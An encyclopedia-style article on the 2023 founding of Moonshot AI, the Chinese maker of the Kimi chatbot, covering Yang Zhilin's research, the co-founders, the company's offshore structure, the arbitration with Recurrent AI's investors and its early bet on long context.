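# The Founding of Moonshot AI in 2023

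## The founders and the early team

Moonshot AI (月之暗面, "the dark side of the Moon") is a Beijing company that makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist then aged 30, founded it in March 2023 with a few other graduates of Tsinghua University. The company released Kimi that October.

Kimi runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece, called a token. Once trained, it can answer questions and write. One token is about four Latin letters or one Chinese character, according to a 2025 profile of Moonshot in The Wire China. A model's context length is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central operation, attention, computes for each token how much weight to give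 the other tokens in the context. Moonshot's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual tasks a person can.

### Yang Zhilin before Moonshot

Yang comes from Shantou, Guangdong, and entered Tsinghua in 2011. Caixin Global's machine-generated English summary of a 2026 profile says he started in thermodynamics and switched to computer science after reading about a programmer in a Haruki Murakami novel. He joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, who later co-founded Zhipu (now Z.ai), a Moonshot competitor. The Wire China counts Tang among Yang's mentors.

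At Tsinghua, Yang was the drummer in a student rock band called Splay, named after the splay tree, a data structure that makes recently used items quick to find again. Caixin Global describes him as the songwriter as well, while Aresu, in *Zhilin Yang, who is the Chinese drummer and creator of Kimi*, describes him as the singer. The guitarist was Zhou Xinyu, who later co-founded Moonshot with him. One of the company's meeting rooms is now named after the band.

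After graduating in 2015, Yang went to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate, which he finished in four years. His advisers were Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who also directed AI research at Apple, and William Cohen of Google. Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) lists internships at Google and Meta during the doctorate, though The Wire China writes that he "later worked" at both companies. He also wrote papers with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

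Yang described these years to the journalist Zhang Xiaojun in February 2024, in a conversation translated as *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*. He settled on language models in 2017, when they were mainly used to rank candidate transcriptions from speech recognisers. By his account he learned most at Google, where he began working on transformer-based language models at the end of 2018. He came away disliking "detailed woodcarving", his phrase for inventing intricate network designs that gain a little accuracy on one small dataset. He preferred methods that are general enough to cover every problem and that improve with more computing power. He also thought Google was poor at acting on that idea, because small groups each pursued their own version of it. Yang gave this account while his company was raising money, and it suits the company's story. However, the two papers for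 which he is best known do date from this period, and both concern general ways of training a language model.

### Transformer-XL and XLNet

In *Transformer-XL* (2019), Zihang Dai, Yang and colleagues tried to remove a limit on how much earlier text a transformer could use. Dai and Yang contributed equally, and both listed Carnegie Mellon and Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, as their affiliations.

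Researchers at the time usually cut a long text into segments of a few hundred characters and processed each one separately, so a model could not use anything in one segment to make predictions in the next. The opening tokens of every segment also had almost no context, since the cut often fell mid-sentence.

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state, from the hidden states of the layer below. Dai and colleagues kept the previous segment's hidden states in memory. When processing a new segment, each layer could use both the stored and the current states from the layer below. The stored states stayed fixed, so the training adjustments never had to run back through the older text.

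Stacking layers extends the model's reach. If each segment has four tokens and the network has three layers, a token in the fourth segment draws, at layer three, on layer-two states from the third segment. Those states contain information from layer one of the second segment, which contains information from the words of the first. Information has then travelled three segments, or about twelve tokens, where a conventional transformer would have stopped at four. The maximum reach is therefore roughly the number of layers times the segment length. The largest model that Dai and colleagues trained on enwik8, a character-by-character benchmark made from Wikipedia, had 24 layers and used 784 characters at a time in training, so its maximum reach was roughly 24 × 784 = 18,816 characters.

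Reusing old states causes a problem with word order. Transformers of the time labelled each token with its position in the segment. In *Transformer-XL*, a post on Google's research blog, Yang and Le (2019) give the example of two joined segments whose positions are numbered 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, so that the network cannot tell an old token from a new one. Transformer-XL solved this by encoding the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions.

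The model made good use of text over a much shorter distance than the theoretical maximum. Dai and colleagues measured this distance by lengthening the context until more text stopped improving predictions appreciably. On the hardest tenth of cases, their larger model benefited from about 900 words of context, compared with 500 for the best recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time. A smaller version reached 700, compared with 128 for an ordinary transformer of equal size. On WikiText-103, a collection of 28,000 Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from the previous best of 20.5 to 18.3. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The previous record-holder had nearly as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so size explains little of the difference. The paper's most quoted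 figure, a speed-up of more than 1,800 times in evaluation, is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with a procedure that reprocessed a whole segment for every prediction.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) addressed the training task in *XLNet*. Google's developers had trained BERT, the leading model at the time, by hiding about 15% of the tokens in a text and having the network fill them in from the words on both sides. This gave BERT the context from the right that a strictly left-to-right model lacks. But BERT's training treats the hidden words as independent of one another, and the special symbol that marks a gap never occurs in the texts people later give the model.

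XLNet still predicts one token at a time but varies the order. A sequence of five tokens, for example, has 120 possible orders. For each training text, the procedure picks one order at random, and the network predicts each token from those that come earlier in that order, wherever they are in the sentence. Every token keeps its true position in the text, and only the order of prediction changes. Over many random orders, the network learns to use context from both sides.

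Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the phrase "New York is a city", with "New" and "York" as the words to predict. The two methods maximise these quantities:

- BERT: p(New | is a city) × p(York | is a city)
- XLNet, when the order puts "New York" last: p(New | is a city) × p(York | New, is a city)

Only XLNet's second factor accounts for "York" being likely after "New". The network had to know which position it was predicting without being given the word there, so Yang and colleagues gave it two parallel sets of hidden states, one with the word's content and one with only its position. Training was slow when the model had to predict every token in a random order, so the largest model predicted only about the last sixth of the tokens in each order.

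Yang and colleagues reported that XLNet beat BERT on 20 tasks. The most informative comparison is one in which they trained XLNet on BERT's data with BERT's settings and set it against the best of three BERT variants. XLNet came out ahead on all eleven datasets, by margins that varied a good deal:

| Dataset | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 74.0 | 81.2 |
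| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 94.0 | 94.4 |

The full XLNet trained on about 33 billion word pieces, more than eight times as many as in that test. By then Facebook had released RoBERTa, which was essentially BERT trained longer on more text. XLNet scored higher than RoBERTa on RACE, 85.4 to 83.2, but RoBERTa was slightly ahead on RTE, 86.6 to 85.9. Much of the full XLNet's advantage over the original BERT evidently came from more data and training, and a smaller part from the new order of prediction.

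*XLNet* had more than 10,000 citations by 2025, according to The Wire China, but its scores date from a time when researchers judged language models mostly on classification and short-answer tests. Yang said in early 2024, in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, that people stopped enlarging BERT because it would not be able to write an article at any size. Of the two papers, *Transformer-XL* is closer to Moonshot's later work, since the company made long context its first technical priority.

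### Apple, Recurrent AI and the early Chinese models

Salakhutdinov told The Wire China that Apple tried to recruit Yang after his doctorate, and that Yang could have had a postdoctoral post at Stanford or MIT. Apple did not respond to the outlet's request. Combs (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says*, likewise attributes the story to a former professor. Salakhutdinov was in a position to know, but neither Apple nor any document has confirmed his account.

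He also remembers Yang saying "If I don't do a start up, I will always regret it." Tech Buzz China dates the founding of Yang's AI software company, Recurrent AI (循环智能), to 2016, early in his doctorate, so when he returned to China in 2019 he was choosing to work on an existing company. According to Caixin Global, his co-founders at Recurrent AI were Zhang Yutao, a Tsinghua classmate, and Chen Qicong, another Carnegie Mellon graduate, and the company raised nearly $100 million.

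Recurrent AI brought Yang into the first Chinese efforts to build very large language models. Caixin Global reports that the company worked with Huawei Cloud on Pangu NLP, a 2021 model billed as the first Chinese-language model with 100 billion parameters. Yang also worked on Wu Dao, a large-model project of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Tech Buzz China lists the academy among his former workplaces. Yang has said he was already looking for people for a new team when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He and Zhang Yutao left Recurrent AI early in 2023, and several of the company's investors later contested their departure.

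### Zhou Xinyu, Wu Yuxin and Zhang Yutao

Secondary accounts disagree about where Zhou Xinyu worked before Moonshot. The affiliations on research papers are a better guide, at least for the year of each paper. *ShuffleNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) lists all its authors as employees of Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company also known as Face++, and lists Zhou and Xiangyu Zhang as equal contributors.

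*ShuffleNet* describes an image-recognition network small enough for a phone. A large share of the arithmetic in such networks goes into mixing their channels, the separate maps of features that a layer computes. Zhang and colleagues divided the channels into groups and mixed only within each group, which takes far less arithmetic but stops information from passing between groups. They then rearranged the channels between layers so that each new group drew on all the old ones. On a mobile processor, the network ran about 13 times as fast as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, at comparable accuracy. Zhou's published background was thus in reducing the computation that image networks need, rather than in work on text. Caixin Global reports that he is responsible for model training at Moonshot.

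Wu Yuxin came from computer vision too. He and Kaiming He wrote *Group Normalization* (2018) while both worked at Facebook AI Research. Deep networks train more easily if each layer's outputs are rescaled to a common average and spread. The standard method, batch normalization, calculates the average and spread over all the images a processor handles together, so it becomes unreliable when memory allows only a few images at a time. Group normalization calculates them within each image, over groups of channels. With 32 images per processor, its error rate on the ImageNet recognition test was 24.1%, against 23.6% for batch normalization. With two images, its error rate was still 24.1%, while that of batch normalization rose to 34.7%.

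Less is publicly known about Zhang Yutao. Caixin Global names him as Moonshot's chief technology officer, and The Wire China confirms that he is a Tsinghua graduate and one of the founders. Unlike Zhou and Wu, he had already built a company with Yang.

### Who counts as a co-founder

Sources list three, four or five founders. Short biographies of Yang often name only him, Zhou and Wu. The Wire China adds Zhang Yutao (张宇韬), and reported in 2025 that all four were still at the company. The fifth is Zhang Yutong (张予彤), whose name is easy to confuse with Zhang Yutao's. She was a partner at the venture capital firm GSR Ventures and later became Moonshot's president. Some of the short biographies also say Wu was in the band Splay with Yang, but The Wire China and Caixin Global mention only Zhou as Yang's bandmate.

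| Person | Known earlier work | Named as a co-founder by |
|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin | Google Brain and Meta (internships), Recurrent AI | all accounts |
| Zhou Xinyu | Megvii (2017) | The Wire China, Caixin Global |
| Wu Yuxin | Facebook AI Research (2018) | The Wire China |
| Zhang Yutao | Recurrent AI | The Wire China, Caixin Global |
| Zhang Yutong | GSR Ventures | Yang |

Wu's absence from the Caixin Global summary probably means little, since the summary mentions only the two university friendships it presents as central to the company. The larger disagreement is possible because "co-founder" has no fixed legal meaning and can refer to the people who started the work, the first shareholders, or anyone the company later gives the title. The three-name version fits the story of student friends who started a company, but it leaves out the man who came with Yang from Recurrent AI. Yang's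 inclusion of Zhang Yutong matters more than a label usually would, because her shares in Moonshot became part of the dispute with Recurrent AI's investors. The list of four is the most useful for identifying who brought technical experience to the company in 2023.

### The record the company claimed

Moonshot claimed on its website that core members of its founding team had helped develop Google's Gemini and Bard and Huawei's Pangu NLP, according to an early 2024 TechNode report. It also claimed that Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and the image generator Stable Diffusion had adopted some of those members' core technologies. The claims, as TechNode reported them, did not include the members' names.

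The link to Pangu is the easiest to trace, because Recurrent AI's work with Huawei Cloud connects both Yang and Zhang Yutao to it. The Stable Diffusion claim is also supported, since Stable Diffusion's networks use group normalization and Wu, the method's first author, was at Moonshot from the start. Wu and He had tested the method only on image and video recognition, and mentioned image generation as something others could explore.

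PaLM and LLaMA both represent word order with rotary position embedding, a technique that Su Jianlin and colleagues published in 2021. Su later did research at Moonshot, but neither The Wire China nor Caixin Global lists him among the founders. *Transformer-XL* also encodes the distance between tokens, but with a formula that neither PaLM nor LLaMA uses. The claim is therefore fair if it refers to someone Moonshot later employed, but it is unproven for the team of March 2023.

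The claim about Gemini and Bard is the hardest to link to a particular founder. Google announced Bard in February 2023 and Gemini that May, about four years after Yang worked there. Zhang Yutao was at Recurrent AI until early 2023. Wu's career is unaccounted for in the five years after his 2018 paper, as is Zhou's after his 2017 paper, so either could have worked on a Google model during that time. It is equally possible that the claim refers to an early employee who was not a founder.

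## How the company was set up and the dispute over it

### The funding and hiring windows

Around the new year of 2023, Yang spent a month or two in the United States looking for people to talk to about a new company, as he recalled a year later in his Tencent News interview with Zhang Xiaojun. He thought AGI called for an independent company, which would need a lot of money and many good researchers at the same time, and he credited ChatGPT with making both available.

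One night he estimated the amount of computation, the cost of training, the cost of running the model for users and the number of users, and concluded that he had to raise at least $100 million within a few months. He did not give Zhang the individual figures. He said the calculation did not take long, but he could not tell many people about it because nobody would have thought it possible.

He started on the first funding round in February 2023, while he was still in the US, but most of the money came from investors in China. By his account, the opportunity lasted about a month. In December or January, investors had not yet reacted to ChatGPT and the pandemic was still a problem, and by April he would have had "basically" no chance. Hiring came slightly later. In March and April, many researchers decided that large models were the only thing worth working on for the next ten years. Most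 of them had spent the previous two years on older kinds of AI. The first round raised less than $100 million, and the company passed that figure later in the year.

Yang's experience is good evidence that February was a workable time to raise money, but he was guessing about January and April, when he didn't try to raise a round. In the same interview, he rejected the idea that investors had lost interest in model companies in the second half of 2023, pointing out that Moonshot had closed a round then. He may be right about both the one-month window and the later interest, since a company with a team and a product can raise money when a newcomer can't, but then the window can apply only to first rounds.

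### Founding and registration dates

Tencent News gave 1 March 2023 as the day Moonshot was established, and most later accounts say March. The company was legally registered afterwards, and *月之暗面资本化进程提速* (李, 2026), a National Business Daily article, gives the month as April 2023 on the basis of public records. Aifun.cc, a directory of AI companies, gives the exact day as 17 April. The directory misspells Yang's given name and would be weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the newspaper on the month.

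Both dates can be right, since the team probably counts 1 March as its start and registered the Beijing company about seven weeks later. Some accounts also put the public announcement in April, around the time of registration. So Yang was raising money about two months before the Beijing company legally existed. Startups often do this because investors can agree on terms before there is a company to pay.

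### The Beijing, Hong Kong and Cayman companies

Moonshot used a structure common among Chinese technology startups with dollar investors. The investors buy shares in a holding company outside China, often in the Cayman Islands, and the holding company controls the business inside China. In sectors where China restricts foreign ownership, such as internet and telecoms, the holding company controls a local company through contracts instead of owning it. This contractual arrangement is called a variable interest entity (VIE). Holding a Chinese business through a foreign parent is more generally called a red-chip structure.

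The Wire China, using the corporate database WireScreen, reported that the founders directly held the Beijing company. Moonshot's other operations were under a Hong Kong holding company, whose only shareholder was Moonshot AI Ltd in the Cayman Islands.

The most precise figure available for Yang's ownership comes from Caixin Global, which reports from corporate filings that he owns about 51.8% of the domestic company in Beijing. His share of the whole business is probably much smaller, because outside investors in a VIE structure hold their shares in the foreign parent and do not appear among the local company's owners. Nobody has published Yang's stake in the Cayman parent.

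Chinese regulators became stricter about foreign parent companies in 2026, as Moonshot prepared for a Hong Kong listing. Moonshot had some reason to hope it could list with a Cayman parent, since its competitor MiniMax had already done so there. Caixin Global's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026) estimated that Moonshot would need six to twelve months to untangle $2.2 billion in offshore investments. Moonshot first sought an exemption, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* reports that it gave up after officials made clear that an exemption was unlikely. In May, Moonshot told shareholders by email that it would dismantle its offshore structure.

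On 29 July the Beijing company changed from a limited liability company into a joint-stock company, a standard step before a listing. According to 李, Yang became chairman and manager, Zhou Xinyu moved from manager to director, and Zhang Yutao stayed on as supervisor, an officer who monitors the directors. Zhang Yutong, president since December 2025, joined the board.

The rest of the unwinding has gone more slowly. It was still incomplete in September, according to people interviewed by the South China Morning Post and cited in 杨 (2026), *消息称月之暗面考虑港沪两地双重上市*. *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), from the business site TMTPost (钛媒体), relays in Chinese the Wall Street Journal's 13 November description of the remaining steps. Moonshot plans to wind up the Cayman company, buy back the early investors' shares in it and have those investors put the money into the main Chinese company. They may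 still be able to trade in dollars through entities outside the mainland. Once they hold shares in the Beijing company, Yang's percentage there should fall to roughly his real share.

A prospectus would settle many of these questions, but Moonshot has not published one. It submitted its listing application confidentially at the start of September, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). Hong Kong applicants that file confidentially can keep the draft prospectus private until a late stage.

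### Leaving Recurrent AI, as Yang tells it

Yang, Zhang Yutao and the chief executive, Chen Qicong, each held 27.19% of Recurrent AI on paper, according to Sun (2024), in *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off*. The three could easily agree among themselves, but Recurrent also had outside investors, who relied on their board seats and their contracts. By Yang's own account, those contracts covered his full-time duties to Recurrent.

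Yang gave his account in a letter on 6 December 2024, after the dispute had become public. Beijing Business Today quoted it a few days later, in an article that Sina reposted in July 2026 as 新浪网's *追踪｜杨植麟“另起炉灶”之争，月之暗面未明之事* (2026). Yang wrote that he and Chen agreed in February 2023 that Moonshot would be a separate company and that Recurrent would receive a share of it for free, and that a written record of these talks exists. By his account, Recurrent's board then approved the arrangement with the signatures of every director, including those appointed by outside investors. The two companies also signed an agreement that fixed Recurrent's shareholding, released Yang and Zhang Yutao from their full-time duties and provided for cooperation. Yang said he had completed every step that Recurrent's investment documents required.

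Recurrent's portion was 9.5% of Moonshot's original shares, a figure both sides use. A person close to Moonshot told Beijing Business Today that Recurrent's shareholders received these shares immediately and were free to sell them.

### The arbitration of November 2024

Five of Recurrent's investors took Yang and Zhang Yutao to the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre in November 2024. In arbitration, a private tribunal decides the case and the proceedings are normally confidential, so most of what is known comes from the parties' statements to the press. The investors alleged that the two men had started raising money and founded Moonshot before obtaining the investors' written waivers. David Morrison, a partner at the law firm MinterEllison who represents both men, replied that the case had no legal or factual basis. He also announced a counterclaim, according to TMTPost's *Moonshot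 AI Faces Arbitration by Former Investors, Defense Lawyer to File Counterclaim* (2024), though Reuters later described his plan only as a defence.

Sources disagree about which five investors went to arbitration. Beijing Business Today named GSR Ventures, Jingya Capital, Boyu Capital, Huashan Capital and Wanwu Capital. TechNode's *Moonshot AI $3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024) gives the same list, with the last name spelled "Wanyu", and adds that Recurrent had seven investors in all. Caixin Global includes 5Y Capital, but in a machine-generated summary. Sun includes Sequoia China, which is unlikely because it would have been suing the founders of a company it partly owned. Sequoia China and ZhenFund had both invested in Recurrent and Moonshot. If they are the two investors who stayed out of the case, Beijing Business Today's list is complete, and the five who went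 to arbitration are the ones who had not invested in Moonshot.

Zhu Xiaohu, the managing partner of GSR Ventures, made the investors' case in public. In a post on 5 December 2024 he claimed that Moonshot had begun as a project inside Recurrent, which had developed it for more than two years. He said the board did not sign the resolution on the separation until January 2024, more than half a year late. He also thought the resolution might be invalid, because one of the directors, Zhang Yutong, had a large and undisclosed interest in the new company. According to Zhu she held 9 million Moonshot shares, or 14% of the total, while Recurrent had received 9.5%. (By these figures Moonshot had about 64 million shares, and Recurrent's part was about 6 million.)

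Zhang Yutong had invested in Recurrent for GSR and was a managing partner at the firm until 2024. Zhu told Beijing Business Today that she received her shares on the day Moonshot was founded and was obliged to tell Recurrent's shareholders and her own partners that day. He said GSR had dismissed her for hiding the shares. When news of her departure came out in April 2024, the reason given was personal career plans, and Moonshot said at the time that she had not officially joined the company.

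Yang replied that he had invited her to be a co-founder because he had little experience of business, strategy or fundraising, and that the shares were payment for her long-term work. The person close to Moonshot called Zhu's description of her shares a word game. She earns the shares gradually over four years and has to meet performance targets to keep them, whereas Recurrent's shares were unconditional.

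Vesting is a fair answer to the suggestion that Zhang Yutong got 14% of the company for nothing, but not to the charge of concealment, since a promise of shares she would earn later still gave her a personal interest in Moonshot's success. The date she accepted the promise would matter more, but neither Yang nor Moonshot has disclosed it. Reporters have found no public comment from Zhang.

Zhu said that Zhang Yutong hid her interest when she signed the board resolution, which he dates to January 2024, but Reuters later reported that she had resigned as a Recurrent director in 2022. She could have signed in another capacity, or resigned from one Recurrent company and stayed on the board of another, but nobody has explained this publicly. If she was no longer a director, the investors' argument that her conflict of interest invalidated the resolution is much weaker. GSR's complaint that she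 failed to tell her own firm would be unaffected, because she was still a partner there.

Yang's and Zhu's accounts of the timing conflict less than their tone suggests. Yang said every director signed, and Zhu said they signed in January 2024. Yang had also told Tencent News that Moonshot completed two funding rounds during 2023. If Zhu's date is correct, both rounds closed before the board had formally consented, although Chen had agreed to the separation in February 2023. Whether that broke any obligation depends on what Recurrent's investment contracts, which are not public, required and by when.

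People outside the case disagreed about the investors' motives. Wang Chao, who founded the Wenyuan think tank, told Beijing Business Today that investors who had missed a success were using the rules to squeeze an entrepreneur, and that they might be right legally but not morally. The person close to Moonshot likewise said that the investors had not believed in the company at first and now wanted its shares. Zhu was indeed known to prefer companies that use large models over companies that build them. But Guan Heng, an investor, pointed out that a fund's partners have to protect the people whose money they manage. If Zhang Yutong did conceal her shares, the investors also had a good reason for not complaining earlier.

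In December 2024 Zhu offered to drop the claims against Yang and his team. He wanted a public apology from Zhang Yutong and said he did not care about the shares, though he also called share compensation negotiable. No settlement followed. By the end of February 2025 both sides had paid their fees and the arbitration centre had formed a tribunal, according to TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025). Yang had offered to give up some shares, but fewer than the investors wanted.

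### The 2026 letter and the price of a settlement

The accusations grew in 2026. On 11 March lawyers for Recurrent itself wrote to Moonshot's investors, and Reuters described the letter that October in a report published as AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026). The lawyers accused Yang and Zhang Yutao of setting up Moonshot without the authorisation of Recurrent's board, making false representations to its investors and enriching themselves at its expense. Two further allegations concerned data:

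- In April 2023, servers holding vital data for large language models went from Recurrent to a Moonshot subsidiary without authorisation.
- In September 2024, someone deleted other key data on Zhang Yutao's instructions.

The lawyers also wrote that Recurrent and its investors were considering a separate lawsuit in the Cayman Islands against Zhang Yutong.

Reuters could not verify the letter's claims, and the letter contained no evidence for those about the data. If true, the data claims would be more serious than a late signature. The first would support Zhu's statement that Moonshot grew out of work done at Recurrent, and the second would mean that data disappeared about two months before the arbitration began. Yang and Zhang Yutao did not respond to Reuters, and Moonshot declined to comment. Yang denied illegal enrichment and other wrongdoing in 2024, but that denial does not address the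 specific claims about servers and deleted files. According to corporate records, both men are still directors of Recurrent's holding company, whose lawyers are accusing them.

Recurrent and its investors want compensation equal to another 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares. One person told Reuters that this could be worth more than $700 million, based on Moonshot's $30 billion valuation in June 2026. That is well below $3.15 billion, which is 10.5% of $30 billion, because the original shares became a smaller part of the company as Moonshot issued new shares to investors. In February 2024, for example, Moonshot reportedly raised over $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.5 billion. The new investors would then have owned about 40% of a company worth $2.5 billion, and every earlier shareholder's percentage would have fallen by two fifths.

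The $700 million figure gives a rough idea of the total dilution up to June 2026. It is 2.3% of $30 billion. If 10.5% of the original shares now amount to 2.3% of the company, all the original shares together amount to about 22%, and shares that Moonshot issued later make up the other 78%. The same ratio can be applied to the other holdings in the dispute:

| Holding | Part of original shares | Implied part of Moonshot, June 2026 | Implied value |
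|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent's existing stake | 9.5% | 2.1% | $630 million |
| Further shares demanded | 10.5% | 2.3% | $700 million |
| Zhang Yutong's stake, as Zhu describes it | 14% | 3.1% | $930 million |

These estimates are based on a figure from one anonymous source. They assume that later rounds diluted all the original shares equally and that an original share is worth as much as one sold to a recent investor. If the demand had been met in full, Recurrent and its investors would have received 20% of the original shares, a little over twice what Yang and Chen agreed on. A settlement in shares also costs more as Moonshot's valuation rises. In July the company began raising money at a valuation of $50 billion before new investment, which would make the 10.5% worth more than $1 billion.

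The people who spoke to Reuters said Moonshot's executives were in settlement talks by October 2026, but did not know whether an agreement was close. One did not expect the dispute to endanger the listing, but thought it could complicate the process by raising questions about ownership, governance and disclosure. The plan to close the Cayman company adds some pressure to settle, since Moonshot has to establish what each early shareholder owns before it can move them to the Beijing company. Neither side has announced a settlement since then.

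## The name, the AGI mission and the first technical choice

### The Chinese and English names

Moonshot's Chinese name, 月之暗面, comes from Pink Floyd's album *The Dark Side of the Moon*, which is Yang's favourite, according to Fortune (2026). When Zhang Xiaojun visited the office in early 2024, a Pink Floyd album was on the white piano at the entrance, and Yang said he did not know who had put it there.

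Aresu writes that the founders wanted the name to celebrate the album's fiftieth anniversary, and some accounts add that the company launched on that anniversary. The *50th Anniversary Edition Box Set* page on Pink Floyd's website gives the release dates as 1 March 1973 in the United States and 16 March in Britain. Tencent News gave Moonshot's starting date as 1 March 2023, exactly fifty years after the American release. The legal registration in April matches neither anniversary. A startup can choose which early step to count as its beginning, so the founders may have chosen 1 March because of the album.

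Yang explained the company's Chinese and English names in an early podcast with the investor Cao Xi, which Shao (2025) translates in part in *Moonshot AI's Founder*. The Chinese name refers to the dark side of the moon. Yang said people usually see only the lit side, and he compared exploring the mysterious dark side to working on AGI. The English name, which is not a translation of the Chinese one, refers to an extremely ambitious project. Yang said he meant something difficult, "like landing on the moon".

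In his interview with Zhang, he also used the word for a way of organising research that he had missed at Google. He wanted his own company to plan from the top while leaving researchers room for new ideas.

"Kimi" is simply the name Yang uses in English, as The Wire China explains.

### The mission and the three layers of AGI

In May 2026, Moonshot AI's GitHub page described its mission as solving ambitious problems "that will lead humanity to AGI". Yang had already told Zhang in February 2024 that AGI was "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". He did not define it precisely, but he expected "some degree of AGI" within three years, meaning that AI would do many of the things people then did, perhaps better than they could. He also disliked the label "Chinese OpenAI", because he thought no AGI company could last by serving one protected national market.

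Yang gave a more technical account that month in an interview with Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese technology publication, where he divided AGI technology into three layers. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* is an English translation of the interview.

The bottom layer is next-token prediction combined with the scaling law, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. Yang said that every company starts from this base and that OpenAI was ahead because it had been investing in it for four or five years.

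The middle layer consists of two unsolved problems. One is how to represent everything in a single form, as a computer does with 0s and 1s. A language model can take in a book or even a video, but it struggles with a large three-dimensional world or all the files on a hard drive. The other problem is the limited supply of human-generated data. Yang compared AI to a black box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation should keep producing intelligence with the data cable unplugged. This would require models to learn mostly from data they generate themselves.

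The top layer contains abilities such as long context, multi-step planning, following instructions and generating different kinds of media. Yang expected companies to differ most in this layer because nobody had solved the underlying problems, and he saw this as Moonshot's opportunity.

The three milestones often attributed to Yang come from the conversation with Zhang. He called long context the first step of the moonshot and named two more:

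- a world model that unifies text, images and other media in one general, scalable architecture
- AI that keeps improving without human data

Yang attached the general architecture to the world model, though some summaries attach it to self-improvement. The two later milestones are the two problems of the middle layer, and Yang thought they would take two or three years. Long context belongs to the top layer. Scaling is not a milestone, presumably because every competitor was already doing it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, works with both text and images, which is some progress towards the first of those two later milestones.

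Yang was less consistent about long context. In his scheme of layers, it depends on the two problems below it, but he also presented it as a solution to one of them. He argued that with a long enough context, a model could read the raw contents of any file and would not need a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. He told Overseas Unicorn that every problem is a long-context problem, and that a context of a billion tokens would solve today's problems.

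His evidence was that successive models had used more context. He estimated that word2vec, a method from 2013, used about five words of context, early recurrent networks about 20, and transformers several thousand. But newer models also had more parameters and more training data, so this history cannot show how much of the improvement came from context length.

### OpenAI's idealism and ByteDance's business sense

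Yang wanted Moonshot to combine OpenAI's technical idealism with the commercial approach of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. He thought a company that ignored commercial value would find it very hard to make a great product.

Overseas Unicorn asked whether investors should hear a story about AGI or about a hugely popular app. Yang replied that AGI and the product were both ends in themselves. He told Zhang that applications were both a means of reaching AGI and the purpose of reaching it.

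The second version fits Yang's reasoning better, because he wanted users partly for their data. He expected a "data flywheel", in which use of a product improves the model and a better model attracts more users. His example was the image generator Midjourney, which he thought had outperformed rivals by learning from its users. He admitted that this did not yet work well for text. Enlarging the model still helped far more, and each new generation made user data from the previous one less useful. He was confident that user data would eventually matter more, but he could not say when.

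Moonshot chose a consumer assistant over business software "from day one", Yang told Zhang, although many competitors considered business customers a safer source of income. He had several reasons:

- He thought narrow products were vulnerable to better general models. Companies that had built customer-service systems for specific tasks had already suffered this way.
- Ordinary users find uses that developers miss. Kimi's users began uploading piles of résumés for it to screen, which Moonshot had not tested before the launch.
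- He believed the lasting value of an AI product was personalisation, which requires people to use it often and tell it a great deal.

The first argument also applies to Yang's own plan. A general assistant faces the same danger if another company has a better general model, and larger companies could afford to give theirs away.

### Why long context came first

Yang said he decided on long context in February or March 2023, as soon as the company existed. He thought of a large model as a new kind of computer and its context as that computer's memory. Memory in ordinary computers had grown by several orders of magnitude.

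Yang also saw long context as his route to personalisation. Developers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which changes its parameters through further training on selected data. Yang expected fine-tuning to disappear eventually. A model with enough context could instead read a person's whole history with it and pick up their preferences. One difficulty is that fine-tuning is done once, whereas the model needs the history every time the person returns.

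The cost of long context comes mainly from standard attention, which works on pairs of tokens. A text of *n* tokens has about *n*² pairs. (Language models usually let a token attend only to earlier ones, which halves the number but does not change how it grows.) Ten times as much text therefore means about a hundred times as many pairs. At one token per Chinese character, the figures for a single attention calculation are:

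- 200,000 characters: 200,000 × 200,000 = 40 billion pairs
- 2 million characters: 2,000,000 × 2,000,000 = 4 trillion pairs

Most of the network's other work grows only in proportion to the length, so the total computation rises less than a hundredfold. But attention takes up a growing share of that computation, and a company that offers very long context to the public for free has to pay for it.

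Moonshot has since published several ways of reducing the computation needed to process long text. In MoBA, each token attends to only a few selected blocks of the text. Kimi Linear combines standard attention with a kind whose computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. Mooncake, the system that runs Kimi for users, stores the intermediate results for text it has already processed for reuse. Transformer-XL reused stored results for a similar reason in 2019.

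### The first Kimi and what followed

Moonshot released Kimi in October 2023. It accepted 200,000 Chinese characters at a time, about the length of a novel. Yang told Zhang that the company had only 30 to 40 people for a long time and that Kimi had cost "a pretty small number", but he did not give the figure.

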